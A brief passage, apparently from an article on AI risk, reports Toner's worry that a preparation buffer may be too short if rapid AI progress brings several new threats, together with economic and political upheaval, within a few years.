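Toner acknowledges that even a well-used buffer may be too short. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Defenders would then have to deal with a new capability before they had finished preparing for the previous one.
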